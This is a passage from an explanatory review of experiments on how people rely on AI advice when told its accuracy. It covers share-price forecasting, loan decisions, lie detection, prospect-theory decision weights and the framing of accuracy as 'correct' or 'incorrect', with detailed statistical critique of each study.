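In the groups that saw only their own results, students learned that they had missed by an average of 8.3% (those with the good tool) or 8.1% (those with the poor tool). They could now see that the good tool, with a 4.9% error, was better than they were and that the poor tool, with an 18.4% error, was much worse. Students with the poor tool chose its forecast on only 20% of charts in the picking task and moved only 17% of the way towards it in the free task. Their average rating of themselves against the tool rose from −0.7 to 1.2.

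The stated figure therefore had a much larger effect on students who knew their own error. In the free task, the gap between the shift rates for the good and the poor tool was 0.046 without practice and 0.264 with it. This increase needs its own test, because finding that one gap is significant and the other isn't doesn't show that practice widened the gap. The published test statistics imply that it widened by 0.218, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well) of about 0.08 to 0.35. In the picking task it widened by 0.135, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.25. Both intervals exclude zero, though only narrowly in the picking task.

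Differences between students support the same explanation. Among students who had the good tool and had seen only their own results, those with larger practice errors relied on the tool more, as they should under the weighting formula. Tse and colleagues found no such relationship for the poor tool.

Even with practice, students' forecasts got worse when they used the poor tool. Among students who knew their own results, the average error in the picking task rose from 6.6% to 7.8%. Their final forecasts were also worse than their first ones in the free task. This is more surprising, because a shift rate of 0.17 is almost exactly the best weight if the tool's errors are unrelated to the student's. The errors may have been correlated, which would make the best weight lower. Students may also have shifted towards the tool's forecast on the wrong charts. A student who ignores the tool on five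 charts and adopts its forecast on the sixth has an average shift rate of 0.17, but doesn't get the benefit of moving 17% of the way on every chart.

Students who also saw the tool's practice results had conflicting information. On those ten charts the good tool missed by 5.9% and the poor tool by only 10.1%, because ten charts are a small sample. In the picking task, these students chose the poor tool's forecast more often than those who had seen only their own results (28% of charts against 20%, a significant difference). In the free task, they moved no further toward it than the other group did. If they had believed the 10.1% figure, the best weight would have been between about 0.26 and 0.38, so their rate of 0.168 was too low by that standard. Students who saw the tool's results also saw a different accuracy, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a side-by-side record.

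The instructions might have encouraged reliance by telling students that their own company had built the algorithm. Tse and colleagues repeated the experiment without the adviser role or the company. The results matched in all but one group, which relied on the tool more when these details were removed.

### Two conclusions that need care

According to the paper's abstract, students relied less on the tool after practice, whether the tool was good or poor. For the good tool, the strength of the evidence depends on the task. The share of charts on which students chose its forecast fell from 62% to 48% (p = 0.002). In the free task, the shift rate fell from 0.515 to 0.435, but this was not significant (p = 0.215). That p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons, and would be about 0.07 otherwise. A real fall in the free task is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

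Tse and colleagues describe the lower reliance on the good tool as algorithm aversion, since these students knew the tool was better than they were. But they also suggest that students without practice expected to miss by more than 8%. If so, students who learned their real error found that they were more accurate than they had expected, and they were right to rely on the tool somewhat less. For example, when errors are unrelated, a student who expects to miss by 12% should give the good tool a weight of 0.86, and one who learns that the figure is 8% should lower the weight to 0.73. This can explain why reliance fell, but not why the shift rate in the free task was only about 0.5 to begin with.

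Relying too little on the good tool did not reduce accuracy much. In the picking task, students who had practised reduced their average error from 6.8% to 6.1% if they had seen only their own results, and from 6.5% to 5.8% if they had seen both sets. The 5.8% was not significantly different from the tool's error. Tse and colleagues conclude that students relied on the good tool enough and on the poor tool too much. This fairly summarises the effect on accuracy, even though the shift rates for the good tool were well below the best rates.

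The abstract also reports that, without practice, reliance on the two tools "did not significantly differ" in the free task, but this doesn't show that reliance was equal. With about 50 students in each group, the test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.16 for the gap. That range includes both zero and 0.148, the gap that was significant in the picking task, so the free-task result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The two results needn't match, though, because the tasks used different charts.

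The interval does rule out a large enough response. For people with an 8% error, the best weights for the two tools differ by at least 0.57, far more than 0.16. So students without practice responded much too weakly to the stated figure, if they responded at all.

Among students with the poor tool, those who had practised and seen their own results also made more accurate first forecasts in the picking task. Their average error was 6.6%, compared with 8.2% for students who hadn't practised, a significant difference. Some of the change in reliance could therefore have come from greater skill or familiarity with the charts rather than from knowing the 8% figure.

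### Stating a figure or leaving it out

Every student in the share-price experiment heard some figure for the tool's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether stating one matters at all. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) included a group that heard no figure in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. They asked 281 online participants to approve or reject ten loan applications using twelve facts about each, such as the applicant's income and credit history and the size of the loan. Participants decided alone, saw the system's recommendation and then decided again. They earned £1.50 plus 10 pence for each correct decision.

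The researchers suspected that people rely too little on accurate systems because they don't really grasp what a percentage means. One group of 87 people saw only the system's recommendations. Another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the 75% figure and an analogy saying that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or French train timetables.

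Telling participants the system's accuracy did not significantly change how often they agreed with it or switched to its answer. Participants made 54% of decisions correctly without the figure and 55% with it. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the system scored 43%. By the rule for two-way forecasts, a participant who believed the stated accuracy of 75% should have rejected a recommendation only when more than 75% sure of the opposite answer. Given the pilot scores, few participants had good reason to be that sure.

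Participants' mistakes were almost evenly divided between accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. Judged by expected results, they still relied on the system too little, because they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

The group that read the analogies scored 48%, significantly worse than the others, although it didn't agree with the system significantly less often. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies drew attention to the risk of following the system, but that can't easily explain the whole loss. The system is right 70% of the time, so a group that rejected more recommendations at random would have to agree with it about 15 percentage points less often to lose six points of accuracy. With around 100 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a drop that large. It is more likely that people in this group followed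 the system on the wrong applications, but the experiment doesn't show why an analogy would cause that.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants' comfort with numbers, measured by questionnaire, had no significant relationship with their reliance on the system. The quarter with the highest scores agreed with the system on 69% of decisions, and the quarter with the lowest scores agreed on 71%. This is some evidence that poor understanding of percentages was not the problem, since people who are comfortable with numbers should otherwise have responded differently. However, the questionnaire recorded how good people thought they were with numbers, so it might have missed a difference that a test would have revealed.

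In a follow-up, 248 other people each saw all three analogies on different loans. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (average ratings of 5.1 and 1.7 out of 6), but their reliance on the tool barely differed between analogies. Everyone in the follow-up saw analogies, so it can't show whether the drop in accuracy would happen again.

He and colleagues conclude that participants probably understood the 75% well enough but overestimated their own ability to judge loans. This would match the share-price results, where the stated figure had little effect until students learned their own error. But the loan experiment didn't measure how accurate participants thought they were, so their overconfidence is inferred from their behaviour. The sample was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a moderate effect, so stating the accuracy may have had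 a small one.

A stated accuracy of 75% may also be too ordinary to change anyone's mind. He and colleagues describe a speed-dating prediction experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019). People agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure or one of 60% or 70%, and about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%.

### What people assume when they hear no figure

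People have some expectation of a tool's accuracy even when they are told nothing about it, and a stated figure can change how much they rely on the tool only if it differs from that expectation. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured this expectation in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an experiment on lie detection, not financial forecasting. They showed 545 Americans transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants picked a contestant in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's picks and could keep their own or switch. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

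The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half the groups learned how accurate the AI was before deciding whether to switch, and the others learned only that an AI had also made picks.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy unknown | Switched to the AI, accuracy stated | Change in people's accuracy, AI's accuracy unknown | Change in people's accuracy, AI's accuracy stated |
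|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whether it was high or low. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked them how many of the AI's five picks were right, the median answer in every group was three, or 60%. Telling people the accuracy was 20% or 40% significantly reduced switching. Telling them it was 60% made no significant difference, as we would expect if they had already assumed that.

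The researchers asked this question at the end, when people's earlier choices might have influenced their answers. They therefore recruited smaller groups who answered before seeing the AI's picks and could earn $1.50 for a correct estimate. These groups also expected about three out of five to be right. Answering first changed how often people later switched, so asking first may also alter the reliance being studied.

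The evidence that disclosing accuracy protected people from the worst AI is weaker than the evidence on switching. With the 20%-accurate AI, people who didn't know its accuracy went from about 31% correct to 26%, while those who did know stayed at about 25%. Both groups ended at nearly the same level, and the first lost more partly because it had started higher. People also saw different transcripts at different accuracy levels, so the safest comparisons are between people who saw the same transcripts with and without the accuracy figure.

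No group in this experiment learned that the AI was more accurate than they had expected, so the results can't show whether that would raise reliance as much as learning it was less accurate lowers it. The 60% expectation may not apply to finance. People might expect more from a loan model that uses structured data, or less from a share-price forecast. If the loan participants already assumed about 75% accuracy, they would have learned nothing new from that figure, and the null result would be little evidence of whether people understand percentages.

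In a more recent experiment, a disclosure left expectations almost unchanged. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. This task isn't financial either. About half the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it did better than most humans, and how often it was right for each age group. The other half read nothing about its accuracy.

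The two groups changed their estimates in similar ways. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, people who had read the figure said 68% on average, and those who hadn't said 67%. Since the disclosure hardly changed what people believed about the AI's overall accuracy, the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if it had. Both groups had room to rely on the AI more. If any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 62% of the time before the recommendation and 66% after it, compared with 76% for the AI.

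Some studies ask people how accurate a tool seems without giving them a figure. Chua, Pal and Banerjee (2023), in *AI-enabled investment advice*, showed 368 people with stock-market experience a fictional AI system's recommendation to buy either an established company's shares or a risky penny stock. Participants said whether they intended to follow the recommendation and then rated the system's accuracy. Someone who likes AI may answer both questions favourably, so a link between the answers doesn't show that stating a higher accuracy would persuade more people. Participants also made no actual investment choices.

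### Misjudging one's own skill

Even people who know a tool's accuracy can rely on it too little if they think they are as accurate as it is. In the lie-detection experiment, people with an AI that was right 60% of the time were on average about 60% confident in their own picks, but only about 37% of those picks were right. If they had been right as often as they thought, they would have had no reason to prefer the AI's picks. Because they were right much less often, they should have adopted the AI's pick whenever they couldn't tell which was better. Among those who knew the AI's accuracy, final answers were right 46% of the time, compared with the 60% they would have achieved by accepting every pick.

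*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Participants were told that an AI was right about 76% of the time, and their own accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers. The study was small, with about 27 people according to its test statistics. Because everyone was told the AI's accuracy, the study can't show how much hearing the figure affected the results.

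The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), which draws on several experiments including the one on loans, concludes that people can rely on an AI too little when they misjudge their own competence and too much when they misjudge the AI's. The share-price results show that misjudging their own competence can also lead people to rely on the AI too much, since students with the poor tool followed it too much when they didn't know they were better than it.

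The face experiment suggests that telling people an AI does better than most humans is a poor substitute for telling them their own score. Participants read such a statement, and the AI's recommendations were more accurate than 98% of participants' own first judgements. But people who think they are better than average can accept the statement and still prefer their own answers. A loan or share-price experiment could test whether a personal score helps by having everyone practise and then showing only half of them how they did. Both groups would have the same experience of the task, so any difference in how they used the AI's stated accuracy would come from knowing their own accuracy.

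## Estimating how much weight a stated accuracy receives

The share-price students hardly responded to a tool's stated error until they learned their own error, and telling the loan participants that their system was 75% accurate made no clear difference. Because people in both experiments also had their own opinions, a weak response could come from how they treated the tool's figure or from how highly they rated themselves. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) removed people's own opinions from the task. After a first experiment on wording, they asked people to value gambles described as following AIs of different accuracy, and used the answers to estimate how much weight people gave each percentage.

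### Values and decision weights

The method is based on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose that following an AI's forecast pays 10,000 yen if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it pays 7,500 yen on average, so someone who cared only about average payoffs would value following it at 7,500 yen.

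Prospect theory replaces both the payoff and the probability with psychological quantities. Each payoff x has a value to the person, v(x), which may grow more slowly than the money does, so that the second 5,000 yen adds less than the first. Each probability p has a decision weight, W(p), which is how much that probability counts in the choice. A gamble with two payoffs, neither of them a loss, is then worth

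W(p) × v(higher payoff) + (1 − W(p)) × v(lower payoff)

When researchers plot the weights against the probabilities, they often find a curve shaped like a reversed S. It climbs steeply near 0%, flattens in the middle and climbs steeply again near 100%. People with such a curve give small probabilities more weight than the probabilities themselves, and large ones less. They might prefer a 1% chance of 10,000 yen to a sure 200 yen, although the chance pays only 100 yen on average. They might also swap a 99% chance of 10,000 yen, which pays 9,900 yen on average, for a sure 9,700.

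### From 174 questions to one curve

In Experiment 2, 20 Japanese graduate students each answered 174 questions over about four hours. The questions covered 11 accuracy levels, from 1% to 99%, and 15 pairs of payoffs. The higher payoff in each pair applied if the AI was right, and the lower one if it was wrong. Kamada and colleagues used the answers to obtain a certainty equivalent for each gamble, which is the guaranteed sum that the student valued as much as the gamble.

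One certainty equivalent isn't enough to work out a decision weight. Suppose a student values a 75% chance of 10,000 yen at 6,600 yen. This could be because every yen is worth the same to the student and the 75% chance gets a weight of 0.66. It could also be because the chance gets its full weight of 0.75 and the value of money grows more slowly than the amount, in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.69.

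The two explanations imply different values for the gamble when the lower payoff is more than zero. If following the AI pays 10,000 yen when it is right and 5,000 when it is wrong, the gamble is worth 8,300 yen under the first explanation and about 8,650 under the second. With enough different pairs of payoffs, researchers can separate the effect of the money from the effect of the probability.

Kamada and colleagues did this with a procedure that Gonzalez and Wu had developed for ordinary gambles. It starts with a guess at the weights and finds the values of money that best reproduce the certainty equivalents. It then holds those values fixed and finds the best weights, and it alternates between the two steps until the fit stops improving. A formula that Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1992 summarises the weights:

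W(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

A single number, g, controls how much the curve bends. At g = 1 the weight equals the probability, and smaller values bend the curve more. Kamada and colleagues estimated g at 0.751. For an accuracy of 75%, 0.75^0.751 is 0.806 and 0.25^0.751 is 0.353. Their sum, 1.159, raised to the power 1/0.751 is 1.217. Dividing 0.806 by 1.217 gives a weight of 0.66.

The table applies the formula to a forecast that pays 10,000 yen if right and nothing otherwise. The last column assumes that every yen is worth the same to the person.

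| Stated accuracy | Decision weight | Average payoff (yen) | Sure sum of equal worth (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 100 | 300 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 7,500 | 6,600 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 9,900 | 9,600 |

The weight equals the stated accuracy at just over 40%. Below that point the students acted as if the AI were more accurate than stated, and above it as if it were less accurate. An improvement near the top of the scale raises the weight more than an equal one in the middle. The 9-point rise from 90% to 99% adds about 0.15 to the weight, as much as the 15-point rise from 75% to 90%.

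The sums in yen would be lower if extra money mattered less to people the more they already stood to win. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that value grows as the 0.88 power of the amount. With that exponent and the same decision weight, the 75% forecast would be worth about 6,300 yen instead of 6,600.

### A decision weight is not a belief

Kamada and colleagues conclude that people misperceive an AI's accuracy, but their experiment measured what people would accept in exchange for a gamble, not what they believed. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 against inferring beliefs from such choices. In a bet on a fair coin, everyone agrees that the chance of winning is 50%, but the weight calculated from people's choices is likely to be lower than 0.5. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes their statement that "decision weights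 do not coincide with stated probabilities". Kahneman and Tversky thought such weights would lead people to make choices that are hard to defend, but they didn't think people had misread the odds.

The fitted weights are also hard to interpret as beliefs. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives the 75% chance of being right a weight of 0.66 and the 25% chance of being wrong a weight of 0.29. If these were the students' beliefs, they would leave a 5% chance that the AI was neither right nor wrong.

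People can still hold wrong beliefs about a tool's accuracy, and researchers can study those beliefs separately. In *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1999), Wu and Gonzalez split a choice into two stages. People first judge how probable an event is, then turn that judgement into a decision weight. With an AI forecast, someone who reads "correct 75% of the time" first judges how likely the forecast is to be right. They may suspect the developer of exaggerating, or think the case in front of them is harder than usual. The second stage determines how much that belief affects their choice when money is at stake.

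A certainty equivalent combines the two stages. To separate them, the researchers could have asked students how many of the AI's next 100 forecasts they expected to be right. A student who answered 75 and still valued the 10,000-yen forecast at 6,600 would have understood the stated accuracy, so a weight of 0.66 is not evidence of a mistaken belief. The face experiment does provide such evidence, because people who had read the AI's accuracy later underestimated it.

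Designers might help people who have misread a figure by wording it more clearly, but this won't change the choices of people who have read it correctly and prefer a smaller, certain sum. It isn't obvious that anyone should want to change those choices.

### A gamble is not advice

Experiment 2 included no forecasts. This matters because decision weights affect a choice between a gamble and a sure sum much more than they affect a choice between two forecasts.

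If a participant is 55% sure that a share will rise and an 80%-accurate tool forecasts a fall, the chance of a fall is 77% on the assumptions set out earlier. If a right answer pays 10,000 yen, switching to the tool's forecast gives a 77% chance of winning that amount, and staying with the original answer gives a 23% chance. The fitted curve gives these chances weights of 0.68 and 0.27, so switching is still better, as it would be under any curve that gives a higher probability a higher weight. Such a curve therefore won't lead someone who has worked out the probabilities correctly to reject a good forecast.

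The curve could lead people to wrongly reject the tool's answer if they applied it to the tool's stated accuracy but not to their own confidence. Suppose someone who is 70% sure of an answer gives that confidence its full weight of 0.70, but gives the tool's 75% a weight of only 0.66. They would keep their own answer when they should have switched to the tool's. Experiment 2 could not test whether people do this, because the students had no answers of their own.

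Gambles are a better model of decisions where the alternative to following the AI is safe. Under the fitted curve, an investor choosing between a sure 7,000 yen and a 75% chance of 10,000 yen would take the sure sum, although the gamble pays 500 yen more on average. The choice between leaving money in a savings account and buying a share that an AI recommends is somewhat similar.

The results for lower accuracy levels are harder to relate to advice because the students couldn't reverse the forecasts of an AI that was usually wrong, as a user can in an up-or-down task. For them, "following an AI that is 40% accurate" meant a 40% chance of the higher payoff. On the fitted curve for the 10,000-yen forecast, following a 40% accurate AI is worth a sure 4,000 yen, while reversing its forecasts would be worth 5,400 yen. For a 10% accurate AI, the two values are 1,600 and 8,100 yen.

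An accuracy figure also means little without the number of possible answers. A tool that is right 10% of the time about whether a share will rise or fall is less accurate than a coin toss, but one that correctly forecasts the share's price to the nearest yen 10% of the time would be astonishing. So when students value a "10% accurate" AI at more than its average payoff, this shows that a small chance of winning can appeal to them, as researchers have often found with ordinary gambles. It doesn't show that people follow bad forecasts too readily.

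Kamada and colleagues defend the bare task by arguing that it isolates the stated figure from other influences. This is an advantage because a gamble with stated odds and payoffs leaves less room than the share-price task did for people to read the tool's error as a sign of how hard the task is. Removing the chart and the person's own forecast also makes it easier to tell how people value a stated chance of winning.

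But the same simplification removes most of what is specific to AI. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated g = 0.61 for ordinary gambles with gains, which bends the curve more than 0.751 does and gives 75% a weight of 0.57. AI is therefore not needed to explain a bend of the size that Kamada and colleagues found. To find out whether the AI description matters, researchers could give the same students the same gambles with and without it, in random order, and compare the two curves.

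### Does stating the accuracy reduce the distortion?

Kamada and colleagues also claim that stating an AI's accuracy makes the distortion smaller. Their evidence is that a g of 0.751 is much closer to 1 than the 0.35 they take from *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022).

That work is about assistive interfaces, software features that offer suggestions or change a user's input to match what the user seems to want. Users must decide when to use these features and when to ignore them. Cockburn and colleagues reasoned that if people overreact to small probabilities and underreact to large ones, they would use inaccurate assistance too much and accurate assistance too little. They then measured users' bias by reanalysing data from an earlier study and found the pattern they had predicted.

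The two values of g are comparable only if they belong to the same formula, because 0.35 can describe very different behaviour in different formulas. In the formula above, it gives an accuracy of 90% a weight of just 0.36, so a 10,000-yen forecast from a 90%-accurate AI would be worth 3,600 yen. Another common formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, also has a single number that controls the bend, but setting it to 0.35 gives 90% a weight of 0.63. When g is below about 0.28, the formula above stops making sense as a description of choice, since it gives some higher probabilities less weight than lower ones.

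Even with identical formulas, the comparison couldn't support the claim. The two sets of data come from different people doing different things, so a gap between them could have many causes other than stating the accuracy. Someone using an interface may keep a poor feature on out of habit, or ignore a good one because doing the job by hand takes only a moment. Such behaviour weakens the link between how good a feature is and how often people use it, so a weighting curve fitted to the data will have a small g even if nobody has distorted a probability.

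The share-price students show that the same pattern can have another cause. Without practice, they chose the good tool's forecast too rarely and the poor tool's too often, as Cockburn and colleagues would predict. Yet students who had seen their own practice results chose the poor tool's forecast less than half as often, although its stated error was the same. Not knowing how accurate their own forecasts were can explain why the students without practice chose it more often, but a fixed distortion of the stated error can't.

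Experiments that randomly assign who is told the tool's accuracy are better evidence on whether stating it helps. The loan experiment found no clear effect, but in the lie-detection experiment, stating a low accuracy reduced switching. Neither experiment estimated decision weights. To test the claim directly, researchers could give everyone the same tool, tell a random half how accurate it is, and ask both groups to choose between sure sums and further forecasts from the tool.

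### Difficulty, noise and the shape of the curve

Economists also disagree about what the inverse-S curve measures in ordinary gambles. Some think it reflects how people feel about risk, while others think much of it comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. People who find the calculation hard may start from a middling sum and adjust it too little for the odds, which would lead them to overvalue poor gambles and undervalue good ones. Enke and Graeber (2023) support the second view with evidence that people who are less sure of their own valuations respond less to changes in probability.

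*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested the idea by removing the risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a "mirror", they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, for certain. The mirror has no risk, so anyone who values it at less than $22.50 has made a mistake.

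The 184 people in the main experiment valued both lotteries and mirrors, and which came first was random. For each set of boxes, they went down a list of sure sums that rose in $1 steps and marked where they began to prefer the sure sum. They overvalued 10% lotteries and undervalued 90% ones, as the inverse-S curve implies, and they did almost the same with mirrors. Across gambles with gains and gambles with losses, the pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors, which carry no risk, as for lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one version also tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62 on a measure that also covered mixed gambles. By Oprea's classification, only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

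If this explanation applies to Kamada and colleagues' students, a value of 6,600 yen for a 75%-accurate AI may reflect the difficulty of the calculation more than any view about the AI or about risk. The values may also depend on how researchers ask for them. In Oprea's experiment, changing the method of asking shifted the values about four times as much as removing the risk did. A g estimated with one method may therefore not hold for another.

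Inconsistent answers can produce a similar curve even when people don't distort probabilities. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that someone whose taste for risk varies from one question to the next can have average certainty equivalents that look exactly like an inverse-S curve. For example, suppose a person weights every probability at its stated value, but is cautious on half the questions, valuing money as its square root, and daring on the other half, valuing it as its square. Their certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of 10,000 yen is 100 yen when cautious and about 3,160 when daring, which averages about 1,630. For a 90% chance, the figures are 8,100 and about 9,490, which average about 8,790. A researcher who read these averages as decision weights would find 0.16 for 10% and 0.88 for 90%, although the person's real weights are 0.10 and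 0.90.

Carelessness has a similar effect, as the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn explains on the research blog Data Colada. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance and too low for a 90% chance. Suppose that a fifth of the answers are random and the rest equal the average payoff. On a scale from 0 to 10,000 yen, the mean answer would be 1,800 yen for a 10% AI and 8,200 for a 90% AI, close to the 1,600 and 8,100 in the table. The match is worse in the middle, where this mixture gives 7,000 yen for a 75% AI and the fitted curve gives 6,600. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the curve.

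Simonsohn mainly criticized Oprea's experiment. With Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, he found that 75% of its participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, median valuations were close to the average payoff for mirrors and followed prospect theory for lotteries. About 21% of all participants also gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25. Simonsohn concludes that many people confused mirrors with lotteries or stopped paying attention.

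Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, in every task, mean values for mirrors still differed from the average payoff in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the mistakes were in that direction. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach people the rules, and people made far fewer errors as they worked through them, so a participant who got an early question wrong may have understood the task by the time the real tasks began.

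Both results can be true of the same people, since at least half of the careful participants may have valued mirrors correctly while most of the others erred in the same direction. But that direction doesn't show why they erred. For a 10% chance of $25, nine tenths of a scale from $0 to $25 lies above the correct value, and for a 25% chance three quarters of it does. People who picked sums at random would therefore also make most of their mistakes in the direction prospect theory predicts. Carelessness could also explain the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, because someone who is careless with one is likely to be careless with the other.

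Direct choices, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, avoid part of this problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split and can't create a preference for long shots over likely gains. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the gambles were real, but not with mirrors. This is good evidence that some of the inverse-S pattern is due to risk. But Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Vieider in which direct choices were nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors, so it remains uncertain how much.

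The two sides disagree less about prospect theory. In a short reply to the blog post, Oprea says it isn't quite right to say the paper rejects the theory. Wakker argues that the mirror results support it. Kahneman and Tversky derived their curves from general features of perception, such as people's limited sensitivity to changes in quantity, and expected similar patterns where there was no risk. On this view, complexity helps to explain why decision weights differ from probabilities, and the weights still usefully describe what people choose.

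For stated accuracy, g = 0.751 can summarise the students' choices, but it doesn't show what caused them. Fatigue may have played a part, since the students answered 174 questions over four hours and tired people give noisier answers. Asking some questions twice would show how consistent each student was, as would counting how often a student valued a less accurate AI above a more accurate one with the same payoffs.

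A riskless version would help show whether the low values come from difficulty with the calculation or from caution. Students could value a contract that pays 75% of 10,000 yen for certain, described as far as possible in the same words as the AI gamble. Researchers could also tell a random half of the students that following the AI pays 7,500 yen on average. That half's values should move closer to 7,500 yen if the calculation is the problem, but stay near 6,600 yen if the students are simply cautious.

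## Wording accuracy as "correct" or "incorrect"

If every forecast is either right or wrong, "correct 80% of the time" and "incorrect 20% of the time" give the same information, so either wording should lead someone to the same decision about whether to follow the tool. Psychologists call describing the same facts in different words "framing", and they have long known that it can change people's opinions. For example, meat sounds better when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat".

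Kamada, Wang and Yuizono tested this in the experiment they ran before the one with 174 questions. They recruited 91 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each participant made 24 hypothetical choices, with no money at stake, between options described in terms of an AI's accuracy.

The questions came from *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020), a study in which 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the 20 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Most of the original results were replicated, although 77% of the effects were smaller.

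Kamada and colleagues report that participants' answers matched the earlier results on 12 of 13 items. Calling a gamble an AI's forecast therefore didn't reverse the preferences groups usually show. But nobody answered the same questions without the AI description, so the match can't show that people treat an AI just like a lottery. Two groups can also favour the same option by very different margins, and with 91 people each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

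Ruggeri and colleagues found a 51–49 split on two of the questions, the choice between a 20% and a 25% chance of winning and the choice between a 20% and a 25% chance of losing. Random variation could easily produce a split that close, so there was hardly a result to match. At least one of the 12 matches must involve one of these questions. The replication's own headline figure, "12 of 13", counts comparisons between pairs of questions, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 12 matches.

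### The same gamble in two wordings

In one question, participants chose between an AI that was correct 20% of the time, for $8,000, and one that was correct 25% of the time, for $6,000. In the reworded version, the first AI was incorrect 80% of the time and the second 75% of the time. An AI that is incorrect 80% of the time is correct 20% of the time, so the average payoffs are the same in both versions:

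- 0.20 × $8,000 = $1,600
- 0.25 × $6,000 = $1,500

Neither choice is a mistake, since a cautious person may reasonably give up $100 on average for a better chance of winning something. But a person who prefers the $6,000 option in one version should prefer it in the other. Probability weighting doesn't predict a difference either, because the chance of winning $8,000 is 20% in both versions.

Some people will change their answer for no particular reason, and those changes should go in both directions about equally often. Kamada and colleagues therefore compared each participant's answers to the two versions. For each of ten pairs, they used a paired test, which checks whether more people moved one way than the other.

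Four of the ten tests were significant, with p-values of .003, below .001, .006 and below .001. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if wording never matters. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .005. Three of the four results pass, and the one at .006 narrowly fails. The Holm correction gives the same protection but relaxes the threshold after each result that passes. Under Holm, the fourth-smallest p-value, .006, has to be below .05/7, or about .007, so all four results pass. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect as a whole.

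For gains, the "incorrect" wording moved choices towards the larger but less likely prize. For losses, it moved them towards the smaller but more likely loss.

The wording had no significant effect in pairs with a certain or near-certain option. People often prefer a guaranteed sum to a larger risky one, so the wording may have had little chance to change their choices. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For example, if 27 of the 91 participants changed their answer on a pair, at least 20 would have to change in the same direction for an exact test to reach significance, a net shift of 14 percentage points.

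Items 14 and 15 in the printed list of questions appear inconsistent with the problems they should mirror. If participants saw these items as printed, comparisons that use them mix a change of wording with a change in the gamble. If the error is only in the printed list, it doesn't affect the results. Anyone reusing the questions should check them against the original survey.

### Why the wording might change a choice

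Kamada and colleagues explain the shift towards the larger prize as a "get-rich-quick" effect and the shift towards the smaller loss as loss aversion. These names describe the pattern well, but they don't explain why the word "incorrect" would make people care more about prizes and losses that were the same in both versions. Loss aversion usually means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. That can't easily explain a choice between two losses, because doubling how much both hurt doesn't change which is worse.

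A simpler explanation is that some people misread the question. Someone who skims "80% incorrect, $8,000" may take it as an 80% chance of $8,000, which is obviously better than a 75% chance of $6,000. Not many people would have to do this. If a fifth of participants misread the question and all chose $8,000, while the rest split evenly between the options, the share choosing $8,000 would rise from 50% to 60%. Misreading would also push people towards the smaller loss, since an 80% chance of losing $8,000 is worse than a 75% chance of losing $6,000.

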